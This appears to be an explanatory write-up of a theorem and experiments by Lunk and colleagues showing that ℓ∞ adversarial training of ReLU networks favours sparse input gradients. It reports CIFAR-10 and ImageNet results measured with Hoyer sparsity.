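Most results on how adversarial training selects a classifier allow any function and assume that the true distribution is known. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Yannick Lunk and colleagues prove a version for two-layer ReLU networks trained on a finite sample. Such a network computes

f(x) = b₀ + Σ aᵢ·max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

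with m hidden units. For n training examples, the training objective is

average loss + εₙ·TV(f) + λₙ·½Σ(aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖₂²)

The middle term is the total-variation penalty from the section on the decision boundary, computed on the sample and applied to the score. The last term is weight decay.

The theorem lets n and m grow while the budget εₙ and the weight-decay coefficient λₙ shrink to zero, under these conditions:

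- εₙ√n/(ln n)^(3/2) and εₙ√m both go to infinity, so the budget must not shrink too fast for the amount of data or the width of the network.
- λₙ/εₙ approaches a positive constant α, so weight decay and the adversarial term remain comparable in strength.

One valid choice is m = n and εₙ = λₙ = n^(−1/3). The first expression in the list is then about 0.19 for a million examples and still below 1 for a trillion, so the limit is very distant.

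Under these conditions, a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that has the lowest possible average loss on the true distribution and, among all such functions, the smallest value of

∫ ‖∇f(x)‖*·p(x) dx + α·[f]

Here p is the total density of the data, and [f] is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network that computes f, including infinitely wide ones. The theorem assumes that the input space is bounded, the class densities are continuous, p is positive everywhere, and some function f with finite [f] attains the lowest average loss.

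To prove this, Lunk and colleagues subtract the lowest possible loss from the objective and divide the rest by εₙ. As εₙ goes to zero, any lasting excess loss divided by εₙ grows to infinity, so only functions with the lowest loss remain. The two penalties stay finite after the division and determine which of these functions minimize the limiting objective.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty is on the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the dual of ℓ∞. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a Euclidean length of about 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and about 1.4. The first has a smaller penalty, so the penalty favours scores that depend on few coordinates at each input. For ℓ2 attacks, the two gradients have the same penalty.

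The theorem's selection rule matters only if several functions share the lowest loss. This can happen with the absolute error |f(x) − y| and labels 0 and 1, because every value from 0 to 1 is optimal where both classes are equally likely. With cross-entropy, the best score at each point is the logarithm of the ratio of the class densities. This score is unique wherever both densities are positive, so the penalties don't affect which function is selected in the limit. Where only one class can occur, no finite score is optimal, and the theorem's assumptions fail. Lunk and colleagues include cross-entropy among the permitted losses, but any sparsity it produces beyond that of the log ratio must arise at finite budgets and sample sizes.

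### Sparse gradients in practice

Lunk and colleagues used cross-entropy in their experiments. In a two-dimensional example with a central square where both labels were equally likely, ordinary training produced a ragged decision boundary inside the square. With an ℓ∞ adversary, long stretches of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, and with an ℓ2 adversary the boundary was roughly diagonal. Training with the total-variation objective and standard adversarial training gave similar results.

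Networks with 18 layers were trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ perturbation budgets, five random seeds per budget, and fixed weight decay. Even small budgets, which hardly affected clean accuracy, reduced the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradients and increased the share of gradient entries below a small threshold. Pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

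Counting small entries can be misleading, because dividing a gradient by ten puts more entries below the threshold without changing their relative sizes. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on the size of the gradient and ranges from 0, when all entries have the same magnitude, to 1, when only one is nonzero. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ budget in both sets of networks.

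Two control experiments on CIFAR-10 support the link between sparse gradients and ℓ∞ attacks. Increasing weight decay without an adversary had little effect on Hoyer sparsity. Training against an ℓ2 adversary improved robustness and changed the ℓ1 norm of the gradients, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same or fell slightly as the attack budget grew. If robust networks tended to have sparse gradients regardless of the attack, Hoyer sparsity should have risen with ℓ2 training too.

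The gradients are sparse only in a relative sense. In two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training (with or without weight decay), 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the total-variation objective. A CIFAR-10-sized gradient with independent Gaussian entries would have a sparsity of about 0.21. On ImageNet, very few entries were exactly zero, although adversarial training brought many more of them close to zero.

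The theorem also does not cover these deep networks. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and requires weight decay to shrink along with the budget. With cross-entropy, the theorem's objective also differs from standard adversarial training, because its total-variation term penalises changes in the score instead of the loss. The two objectives gave comparable robustness on the frog and ship images. In the two-dimensional example, the total-variation objective had better clean accuracy and was more robust to small attacks, while adversarial training was slightly more robust to large ones.

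Lunk and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for standard adversarial training, with the gradient of the loss replacing that of the score. The limiting penalty would then have the same form as the one Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied directly. Such a theorem could explain why both methods favour sparse gradients, but not why the adversarially trained Swin-B had more near-zero gradient entries at a budget of 4/255.
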